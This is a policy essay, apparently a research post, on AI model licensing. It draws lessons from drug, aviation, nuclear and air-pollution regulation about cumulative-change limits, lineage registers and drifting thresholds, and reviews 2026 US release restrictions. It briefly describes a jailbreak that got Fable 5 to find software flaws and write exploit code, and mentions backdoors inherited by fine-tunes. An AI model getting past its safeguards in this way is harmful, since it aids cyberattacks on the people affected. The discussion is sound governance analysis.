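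Careful margins aren't enough by themselves, as *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* concluded from an observational study of real trials. For example, requiring each drug to keep half of its predecessor's effect guarantees only an eighth of the original effect after three drugs. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials, which is a form of fixed baseline. Another remedy is to test all the versions together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatments of different lengths, so that researchers don't have to shorten the treatment in a series of trials.

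The constancy assumption often won't hold for AI, because an old score can stop describing the old model as testers' tools improve. The regulator should therefore keep a working copy of the reviewed version and test it alongside the new one with the same tools.

One of the reasons bio-creep was rare also doesn't apply to AI. Drug companies work against the drift by trying to make their drugs work better, but AI developers cause it by trying to make their models more capable. In the simulations closest to the AI case, each new drug tended to be slightly worse than the current standard. In one of these, with correct statistics, ineffective drugs gained approval in 23% of runs, compared with none when new drugs didn't get worse as the standard did.

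### Looking back across several releases

Anterola and colleagues apply a fixed baseline to the speed of progress. They want to know when AI has begun to accelerate AI research itself, and propose a threshold for any model that makes progress at least five times faster than the old trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the ECI, an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks:

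rate = (latest model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

In its simplest form, the rule compares each new best model from a company with its previous best. This fails if the company releases models often. Suppose the old trend is 16.4 points a year, which sets the threshold at 82, and a company releases a model every month that scores 7 points higher than the last. The company is progressing at 84 points a year, but the rule never applies because consecutive releases are less than three months apart.

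Anterola and colleagues therefore let the comparison go back past several releases until it covers at least three months. The company's third monthly release is 21 points better than the starting model. This is still a rate of 84 points a year, and the company has now crossed the threshold.

They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the old trend. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

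The old trend also has to come from a fixed period. If the rate of progress rose by 50% every year, a regulator that compared each year's rate with the previous year's would always get a ratio of 1.5. If it used the first year's rate as the baseline instead, the ratio would pass 5 four years later.

A company can avoid the threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 30 points in 134 days would just about meet it, but waiting another 30 days would lower the rate to about four times the trend. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may have to check it. The rule also doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by buying more computers, though they argue that either might justify more precautions. And a company could progress at four times the old rate for years without crossing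 the threshold, so the rule can't replace a limit on ability.

### Aircraft: comparing a design with its ancestor

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a US aircraft design by issuing a *type certificate*. Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an approved aircraft had to apply for a new certificate and meet the latest safety standards. This was a light burden while standards hardly changed. When they began to change quickly, the rule discouraged manufacturers from altering their aircraft, even to make them safer, so the government relaxed it.

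The FAA observed in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997) that each model in a series "may differ little from its immediate predecessor" while the last differed substantially from the original. As a result, many newly built aircraft didn't have to meet recent standards.

The FAA adopted a new rule in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). A *substantial* change is so extensive that almost the whole aircraft needs checking again. It requires a new certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet current standards. A *significant* change can use the old certificate, but the changed parts and the areas they affect must normally meet current standards. Other changes can usually rely on older standards. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider relevant earlier changes, however long ago they were made. In 2012 it replaced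 the words "changed product" in the rule with "change and areas affected by the change", to make clear that applicants didn't have to certify the whole product again (*Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, 2013).

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to an older certificate, and some of the standards it had to meet dated from 1967. The FAA and Boeing agreed that the rule required no significant change to the flight deck. The aircraft's new MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that a stall was close. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation. In 2018 and 2019, false activations contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

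After the 737 MAX crashes, several inquiries raised concerns about how the FAA reviewed amendments to existing designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. MCAS was one new feature whose danger Boeing and the FAA misjudged, so the crashes don't prove that accumulated changes were the cause. But the approval process had 93 separate certification plans and didn't require an assessment of the whole aircraft's operating risk, which would have given reviewers another chance to notice the danger.

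Congress ordered a review of the rule in 2020. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), a group of aviation regulators from six jurisdictions proposed deciding whether a change is substantial by comparing the aircraft with a fixed baseline, the design that first received the certificate. The manufacturer could move that baseline forward only by showing that the whole aircraft met every current standard, without exceptions.

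Industry members dominated the committee that worked out the details, and most of its members disliked having a separate baseline. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), they nevertheless suggested how it could work. For airliners, accumulated changes would be substantial if they affected at least three of five characteristics:

1. the main layout or construction
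2. the airframe, for example if the fuselage became more than 40% longer or the wing area changed by more than 30%
3. critical systems or the way pilots interact with them
4. the type of propulsion
5. thrust or maximum take-off weight, if it changed by more than 45%

The committee opposed relying on any single number, because the same percentage can mean very different things. One Cessna business jet had gained up to 87% in weight or thrust without needing an almost complete recheck, while an Airbus family had gained about 30%. But if there are several limits, a manufacturer could stay just below each one. It could lengthen the fuselage by 39%, enlarge the wing by 29% and raise thrust by 44% without exceeding any of them.

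A company can also divide a change into several modifications, each with its own supplemental type certificate. The committee said that if the modifications depend on each other, the FAA must assess them as one change. If each can work alone, the installer checks that they are compatible. An AI regulator would need a similar test for a developer that released new tools, a fine-tune and a larger token budget as three separate updates.

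The reform was still unfinished in mid-2026, almost 30 years after the FAA described the problem. The agency's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends writing the comparison with the reference design into the regulation.

### Nuclear plants: using up part of the margin

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence based on a detailed safety analysis. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations lets the operator change the plant without a licence amendment if the change passes a series of tests. The change must not, for example, cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or make a new type of accident possible. The operator evaluates the change, keeps the records and sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every two years.

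The operator compares each change with the updated safety analysis, which includes the effects of earlier changes. The baseline therefore moves, and the rule doesn't limit the total of the minimal increases over any period. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed provides some protection. It treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal only if the increase is no more than 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit.

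Under this rule, a model scoring 45 in the AI example would start 15 points below the threshold of 60. The first update could gain 1.5 points, the second 1.35, and so on. The model could score 52.8 after seven updates and 58.5 after 22, but it could never reach 60. This is much better than a constant allowance. However, the eleventh update could take the model to about 55.3, just inside the regulator's 5-point safety margin, so the regulator should measure the gap to 55 rather than 60. The permitted steps would also soon become too small for any test to measure.

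The best-known dispute over section 50.59 involves the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators between 2009 and 2011 without a full licence amendment, treating the new design as close enough to the old one not to need it. The new generators had hundreds more tubes and no longer had a central support. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

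Critics accused Edison of avoiding review, which it denied. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed an opportunity in 2009 to question the company's evaluation. A licence review might not have found the fault, because the designers' computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam. But the case shows the risk of letting a company decide whether its own change is minor, especially when it replaces a major component with one that has the same name and function.

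### Air pollution: adding up five years

Under the Clean Air Act, a large factory or power plant in the United States needs a permit, and often new pollution controls, before it makes a *major modification*. The usual test for sulphur dioxide has two steps. Regulators first check whether the project will add at least 40 tons a year. If so, they add the plant's other recent increases and subtract its decreases, normally going back five years before construction. The project is a major modification only if the net increase is also at least 40 tons a year.

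This *netting* mostly works in the company's favour, although it looks like a cumulative limit. A project that adds 50 tons can avoid the permit if the company closed an old boiler two years earlier and saved 20. But if a company adds 30 tons in each of three separate projects, none of them gets past the first step, so nobody adds the three increases together.

The Act has a stricter rule for organic compounds in some areas with serious ozone pollution. An increase there counts as minor only if the plant's total net increase over any five consecutive calendar years is no more than 25 tons. A factory that adds 10 tons a year exceeds the limit in the third year. One that adds 5 tons a year never exceeds it, because its total for any five years is exactly 25 tons, even though it has added 50 tons after ten years. A time window catches only fast accumulation, while a fixed baseline also catches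 slow accumulation.

Companies have found other ways around these rules. They can split one project into several, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats "substantially related" projects as one. Under a policy that took effect in 2018, it presumes that projects at least three years apart are unrelated, so companies know how long to wait. Companies other than power producers can also use their busiest two years of the previous ten as the baseline, which leaves more room for an increase.

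Power companies relied heavily on an exemption for routine maintenance. In 2003 a federal court ruled that Ohio Edison should have obtained permits for 11 projects at its Sammis coal plant between 1984 and 1998. The company had treated them as routine, but they cost about $136 million and included replacing major parts of the boilers. An AI licence that exempts "maintenance updates" will need to limit what developers can include in them.

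### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a new review after a fixed time, however small the changes have been. Inspectors can enforce it easily because they only need to check the date. Congress asked the FAA to consider setting a date after which nobody could amend an aircraft's type certificate. The research organisation MITRE studied the idea and found "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Daily's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. MITRE preferred to identify the standards that matter most for safety and make it harder for manufacturers to avoid those. The international regulators reached a similar conclusion, but also recommended a process for deciding when a new standard should have a deadline after which no design could claim an exception.

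The case for expiry is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because better tools can make an unchanged model, unlike an unchanged wing, more dangerous within a year. But a full review of every unchanged model would waste much of the regulator's time. If 30 licences expired each year and staff could complete only 20 reviews, the backlog would grow by 10 a year. The regulator would then have to withdraw models that people depend on or extend their licences without a review.

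A cheaper approach is to let the test results expire instead of the whole licence. The developer would repeat the dangerous-capability tests each year with current tools, and would need a full review only if the results had changed or the model was close to a threshold.

### Limits on chain length

A regulator could also limit the number of versions that a developer may release between full reviews. This limit is easy to check, but it ignores the size of each change. With a limit of three, the developer in the opening table could take its model from 45 to 60 in three steps of 5 points without a full review, while a developer making corrections of a tenth of a point would need one for its fourth correction. Developers would respond by saving up small changes and releasing them together, which would delay useful fixes and make it harder to find out which change had caused a problem.

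The mesh and da Vinci families give no reason to think that a particular number of generations is dangerous. It is still worth limiting chains by banning developers from using a model that was excused by comparison as a reference for another. Under this rule, a developer could release as many versions as it likes.

### Lineage registers

Regulators can enforce a fixed baseline only if they know which model serves as the baseline. A *lineage register* would record each version's parent, so that anyone with access could trace a version back to the last full review.

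Medical device lineages become hard to trace within a few generations. Robles tried to trace all 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. The records clearly identified the immediate predicates of 99% of them, but he could completely trace only 79% through two generations, 34% through three and 9% through four. The FDA's database rarely contained documents for devices cleared before 1996, and some documents gave only a trade name that could refer to several products. Because one missing record breaks every chain that passes through it, a register has to be nearly complete to be useful.

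The register has to contain evidence as well as links between models. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of surgical robots in which only 7.3% of clearances included clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data. For an AI model, each entry should give the parent or parents, the type of change, the compute used, the test results and the tools used to produce them. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, so that an inspector can check that the company is running the version it registered.

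With these entries, simple software could add up the changes and warn the regulator when a model was near its limit. Another automatic warning could work like the product codes that Lefkovich and Rothenberg used to find important changes in a family of devices. Each model's entry could include a short profile of its main uses and abilities, and an inspector could look more closely whenever a new version's profile differed from its parent's. Like product codes, the profiles would miss some changes and exaggerate others, so inspectors should use them only to help decide where to look.

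A register takes less work than a full review, but it has drawbacks. Developers would have to reveal how they make their models, at least to the regulator, and a database of this information would attract thieves. Some models would also be hard to trace, because merged models have several parents and someone who modifies an open-weight model may not register it or may lie about its origin. The register would be most reliable for large developers, which also make the most capable models, because inspectors can check their records.

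### Reviewing the descendants of a failed model

If a reviewed model turns out to be dangerous, its descendants may be too. A register would let the regulator find them and review them automatically. Nobody did this for the surgical meshes whose ancestors had been recalled.

If every model had three direct descendants, a single model would have 120 descendants within four generations (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Families can also overlap. Robles found more than 17,000 links to third-generation predicates in the orthopaedic chains but only about 3,400 different devices, so each device appeared about five times on average. A flaw in a widely used ancestor could therefore trigger far more reviews than a regulator could carry out at once.

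The cause of the failure should determine which descendants need attention. A fine-tune starts with its parent's parameters, so it may well inherit a backdoor, a deliberately planted behaviour that a secret signal activates. A successor trained from scratch doesn't inherit those parameters, though it could acquire the same fault from shared training data. If the failure came from a badly secured server, models on other servers may be safe.

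A practical rule would begin by notifying everyone responsible for a descendant. Each would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to test their model for the fault or explain why the model couldn't have it. The regulator would suspend a model immediately only if the fault could cause severe harm and the model probably shared it. This would still be expensive for small modifiers, so the original developer should provide the test.

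Automatic review could also make developers less willing to report faults, since one report might trigger a review of all their models. The regulator could reduce this problem by penalising late reports heavily and treating prompt ones leniently.

### Keeping safety fixes fast

Each of these rules can delay a change that makes a model safer. Suppose a developer discovers that a simple trick defeats its model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It can fix the problem in two days, but the fix would take the model past its cumulative limit and trigger a full review, which takes three months. Enforcing the limit strictly would leave the unsafe version in use during the review.

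Aviation regulators have faced this choice before. In 1957 they stopped requiring a new certificate when an airline replaced piston engines with turboprops on certain large aircraft, because the new engines were safer and more reliable. But exceptions can become routine. By 1997 the FAA had granted many exemptions from a rule that required a new certificate if the number of engines changed.

A change intended to improve safety can create a new danger, as when Boeing added MCAS to improve how the 737 MAX handled in unusual conditions. Similarly, an AI developer that retrains a model to refuse harmful requests might accidentally weaken another safeguard.

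An AI licence could let developers release an urgent fix after a short set of automated tests, if they told the regulator the same day and completed the remaining tests within, say, 30 days. The fix should still count toward the cumulative limit. Otherwise a developer could avoid the limit by describing one update after another as urgent.

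## Who sets, moves and enforces the thresholds

A limit on accumulated change keeps a model close to the version that passed full review, but the threshold itself can still move. A regulator can move it on purpose, and under some legal definitions it can also drift without anyone deciding to move it.

### Thresholds that drift without a decision

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 8 in two years. By August 2026, a developer could stay just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and still match a model that would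 have needed 8 × 10^25 operations when the Act took effect in August 2024.

The estimate is rough, since the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which gives a factor of about 3 to 28 over two years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate. Still, if the regulator doesn't change the number, the models just below the threshold become more capable each year. To keep their capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the number at about the same rate.

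A regulator shouldn't use the fall in AI prices to make this correction. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers compete. A developer can even lower it by using more compute to train a small model for longer. A regulator that used the 13-fold figure would cut the EU threshold by a factor of 169 in two years, to about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models in the first place.

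Other definitions set a threshold that rises as the best models improve. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and points out that this benchmark moves. Suppose the best model scores 60 this year and 80 next year. The developer of a model that scores 60 has heavy duties this year and none next year, although the model is just as dangerous. A developer that always stays 5 points behind the leader never has any duties, even when its model reaches 90. A relative definition can help a regulator decide which models to examine first, because the newest abilities are the least understood, but it shouldn't end the duties that apply to older models.

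The AI Act sets its compute threshold as a fixed number, but defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. More efficient training is a reason to lower the number, while the growing size of the best models is a reason to raise it. The Commission could therefore justify a move in either direction.

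### Companies that revise their own thresholds

A company can change its own policy whenever its leadership agrees. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the third version of its policy. This removed the place in the policy where a threshold would have gone, though it removed no existing duty, because the earlier version had only promised to investigate a threshold. Two months later, the company announced a model with exceptional hacking ability.

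Anthropic's general argument for the new policy was that strict limits on one company achieve little if its rivals ignore them. It therefore separated the commitments it would keep alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. This is a reason for a company to promise less by itself, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as evidence that cyberattacks are less dangerous.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

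The clause has some justification, because strict safeguards on one company's product protect the public less if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and the company that benefits from the adjustment decides whether the conditions are met. Under a licence, the regulator would decide. It would also need the clause less often, because it could stop a domestic rival from releasing the unsafe model.

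### Rules for revising a threshold

The people who can move a threshold, and the checks on them, vary widely.

| Scheme | Who can move the threshold | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | It consults national experts. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | From 2027, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year |
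| US Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency | The director consults other officials, with no public notice |
| Company policies | The company | Its own approval process |

A legislature gives the most public notice but may take years to change a threshold. An agency can respond faster and has more technical staff, but the companies it supervises can lobby it quietly. The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because the Commission can change the thresholds without a new law and elected politicians can still block the change.

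None of these schemes makes it harder to loosen a threshold than to tighten it, though there is a good case for doing so. Developers gain from a looser threshold and will keep asking for one, while the people who might be harmed are scattered and seldom take part. Also, the regulator can later relax a threshold that is too strict, but if a threshold is too loose, a developer may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

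One argument against making thresholds very hard to loosen is that some of the first ones will be too strict. Officials may also hesitate to tighten a threshold if they could be unable to reverse it later. A regulator could avoid this by making urgent tightening temporary. For example, it might lower a threshold immediately for six months, and the old threshold would then return unless the regulator published evidence for keeping the new one. To loosen a threshold, it might have to give 90 days' notice, obtain an outside review and list every model that would move to a lower tier.

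Officials who want to loosen a threshold because models above it have caused no catastrophe may have little evidence that it is too strict. If ten such models have each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 26% per model per year, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A clean record is much better evidence about frequent harms, such as fraud, than about rare and terrible ones.

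The regulator can also apply a fixed baseline to the threshold itself. In the opening example, the threshold rose from 50 to 52, then 54, then 56. The law could bar the regulator from raising it more than 3 points in total without the legislature's consent. The regulator would then need consent for the second increase, even if that step looked reasonable by itself.

A total in points means little if the test has changed, so the regulator should keep working copies of several older models and run them on both the old test and the new one. If an unchanged model moves to a lower tier, the regulator has loosened the threshold, whatever the new number is. The regulator may have a good reason for this, but it should have to publish that reason.

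### The US restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of advanced models without a licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials would also design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

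The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define a covered model. It also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no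 specific details of its security concern.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests, in which several less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government didn't publish its reasons, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

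The legal basis was also unpublished. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used them this broadly.

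On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, GovCon Wire reported.

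Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. Government experts ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model widely on July 9. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with US officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

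People still disagree about whether this amounted to a licence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the launch cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. It also reported a White House official's reply that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The executive order indeed requires no permission, but OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it had just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market. For GPT-5.6, the result was much the same as under a licence, since the public got the model only after officials were satisfied. But a future developer might refuse to cooperate, and the order alone gives officials no power to stop the release.

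### A framework that nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1 and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People who attended briefings have described parts of it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews.

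If these accounts are right, the framework may contain the relative definition described above. "State of the art" could mean the best models of August 2026, which would keep older models covered, or the best on the day of the review, which would gradually exempt them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued the government on September 1 for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages of records that month, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". On October 30 the government refused to release another 30 records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages telling AI companies which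 partners could have early access. It argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and reveal confidential customer lists. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), published on November 6, found no court ruling on these arguments.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed cyber test could teach attackers something and developers could train their models to get a particular result on it. But the seven pages of rules probably contain more than test questions. The government could keep the questions secret while publishing the abilities that put a model in the higher tier, the duties that follow and the date of every revision.

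Without that information, the public can't tell whether the threshold has drifted. If a model with the same abilities as Fable 5 reached the market next year without restrictions, the reason might be better safeguards, a higher threshold or a friendlier relationship with the White House. Developers outside the process also can't tell whether their next model will be covered. In August, a group of senators asked for a public, durable framework written into law (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

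### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing can cite these events as a warning that a government that controls the release of important products can use that control to reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocking a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and nobody outside the government can rule out retaliation.

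The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI but thinks the informal system may be worse. A formal regulator has to follow a law, give reasons and allow appeals. In Anthropic's case, officials used a power nobody had expected them to use and negotiated the outcome in private.

This is a good argument for a statute over the current arrangement, but a statute won't remove the danger. An administration that loses a licensing case could still use export controls or cancel government contracts. The Center for American Progress would therefore require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whichever law the government relies on. Outside examiners would also help if they ran the tests and published their findings before political appointees decided. An appointee could still overrule them, but would have to do it openly.

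Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. A full review costing $5 million would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.05% for a company with $10 billion. Stan (2026) makes a related complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* about the US framework, which the administration showed mainly to big companies. Developers of open models were largely left out, although they may benefit from being exempt from the reviews.

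Charging by tier would reduce this problem, because a small company with a weak model would need only a quick test. The government could also pay for the first full review of a small developer's model. It is harder to stop large companies from shaping the standards, because they employ many of the experts. For example, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hopes it will become a basis for industry-wide rules. One of the four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. That criterion is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a legal threshold based on it would shift over time, because the same jailbreak would score lower each time the other tools improved.

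Delay is the most certain drawback. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after the limited launch and lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Those delays are short compared with those in drug approval, but they involved only two developers. They also affected people who use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them.

A legal deadline would limit the delay, but the law must also settle what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to flood the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let a government ban models by leaving the agency short of staff. Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although the FDA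 disputed the data. A licensing system could use automatic approval in the lower tiers, where a mistake does less damage. In the highest tier, the regulator could ask a court for one short extension, and would have to explain what testing remained.

In the United States, licensing may also conflict with freedom of speech. People use AI models to write and publish, so a government could demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approval. The Supreme Court has long been suspicious of laws that require permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it held that the censor must act quickly, go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof. In 1999 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to find export licensing for encryption software unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and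 the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that computer code can be speech, but allowed the government more room to regulate what the code does.

A licence is more likely to survive in court if it depends only on dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network, and forbids officials from imposing conditions on opinions. Even then, a court that treated a model like a film might require the government to prove the danger, which would conflict with the rule that developers should prove their models are below a threshold. The government would then need its own testers and full access to the model, because it couldn't rely on the developer to resolve an unclear result.

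### Appeals and withdrawal

A developer that disagrees with a decision needs someone independent to hear its case, but the 2026 restrictions offered little opportunity for this. The executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The 2018 export law, if the government did rely on it, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional, but it would struggle to challenge one for relying on weak technical evidence.

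A licensing law could send appeals to judges with security clearances, assisted by technical experts whom neither side employs. The court would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, since a model may be out of date within a year. While it considered the case, a new model in the highest tier would stay off the market. A model already in use would normally remain available unless the regulator showed that it could cause severe harm in the meantime.

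Developers should be able to appeal some decisions without going to court. Under the AI Act, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider its decision to designate a model as posing systemic risk, but must wait at least six months and give new, detailed reasons. This is useful for correcting a threshold decision as evidence improves, though six months is a long time for a developer whose model the regulator misjudged at the start.

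The law should let outsiders appeal as well. Developers have no reason to challenge a decision that is too lenient, so if only they can appeal, courts will correct only the decisions that are too strict, and the threshold may gradually loosen. The law could give independent researchers or state governments the right to challenge a decision to approve a model or raise a threshold. The court could require new technical evidence before hearing such an appeal, to prevent competitors from using appeals to delay each other.

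Withdrawing a licence is harder than refusing one because people may already depend on the model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, who lost access within hours. The regulator should be able to take less drastic steps first, such as ordering a fix by a certain date, blocking one type of request, or limiting access to vetted users. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it sent blocked requests to an older model, so most users could carry on working. A licence could require every developer in the higher tiers to keep an approved older version ready for this purpose.

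The regulator should still be able to order the immediate and complete withdrawal of a model that is helping with a serious attack or that the developer can no longer control. In return, it should have to give the developer its evidence the same day and publish a summary within a week. The order would expire after a month unless the regulator had gone to court to continue it.
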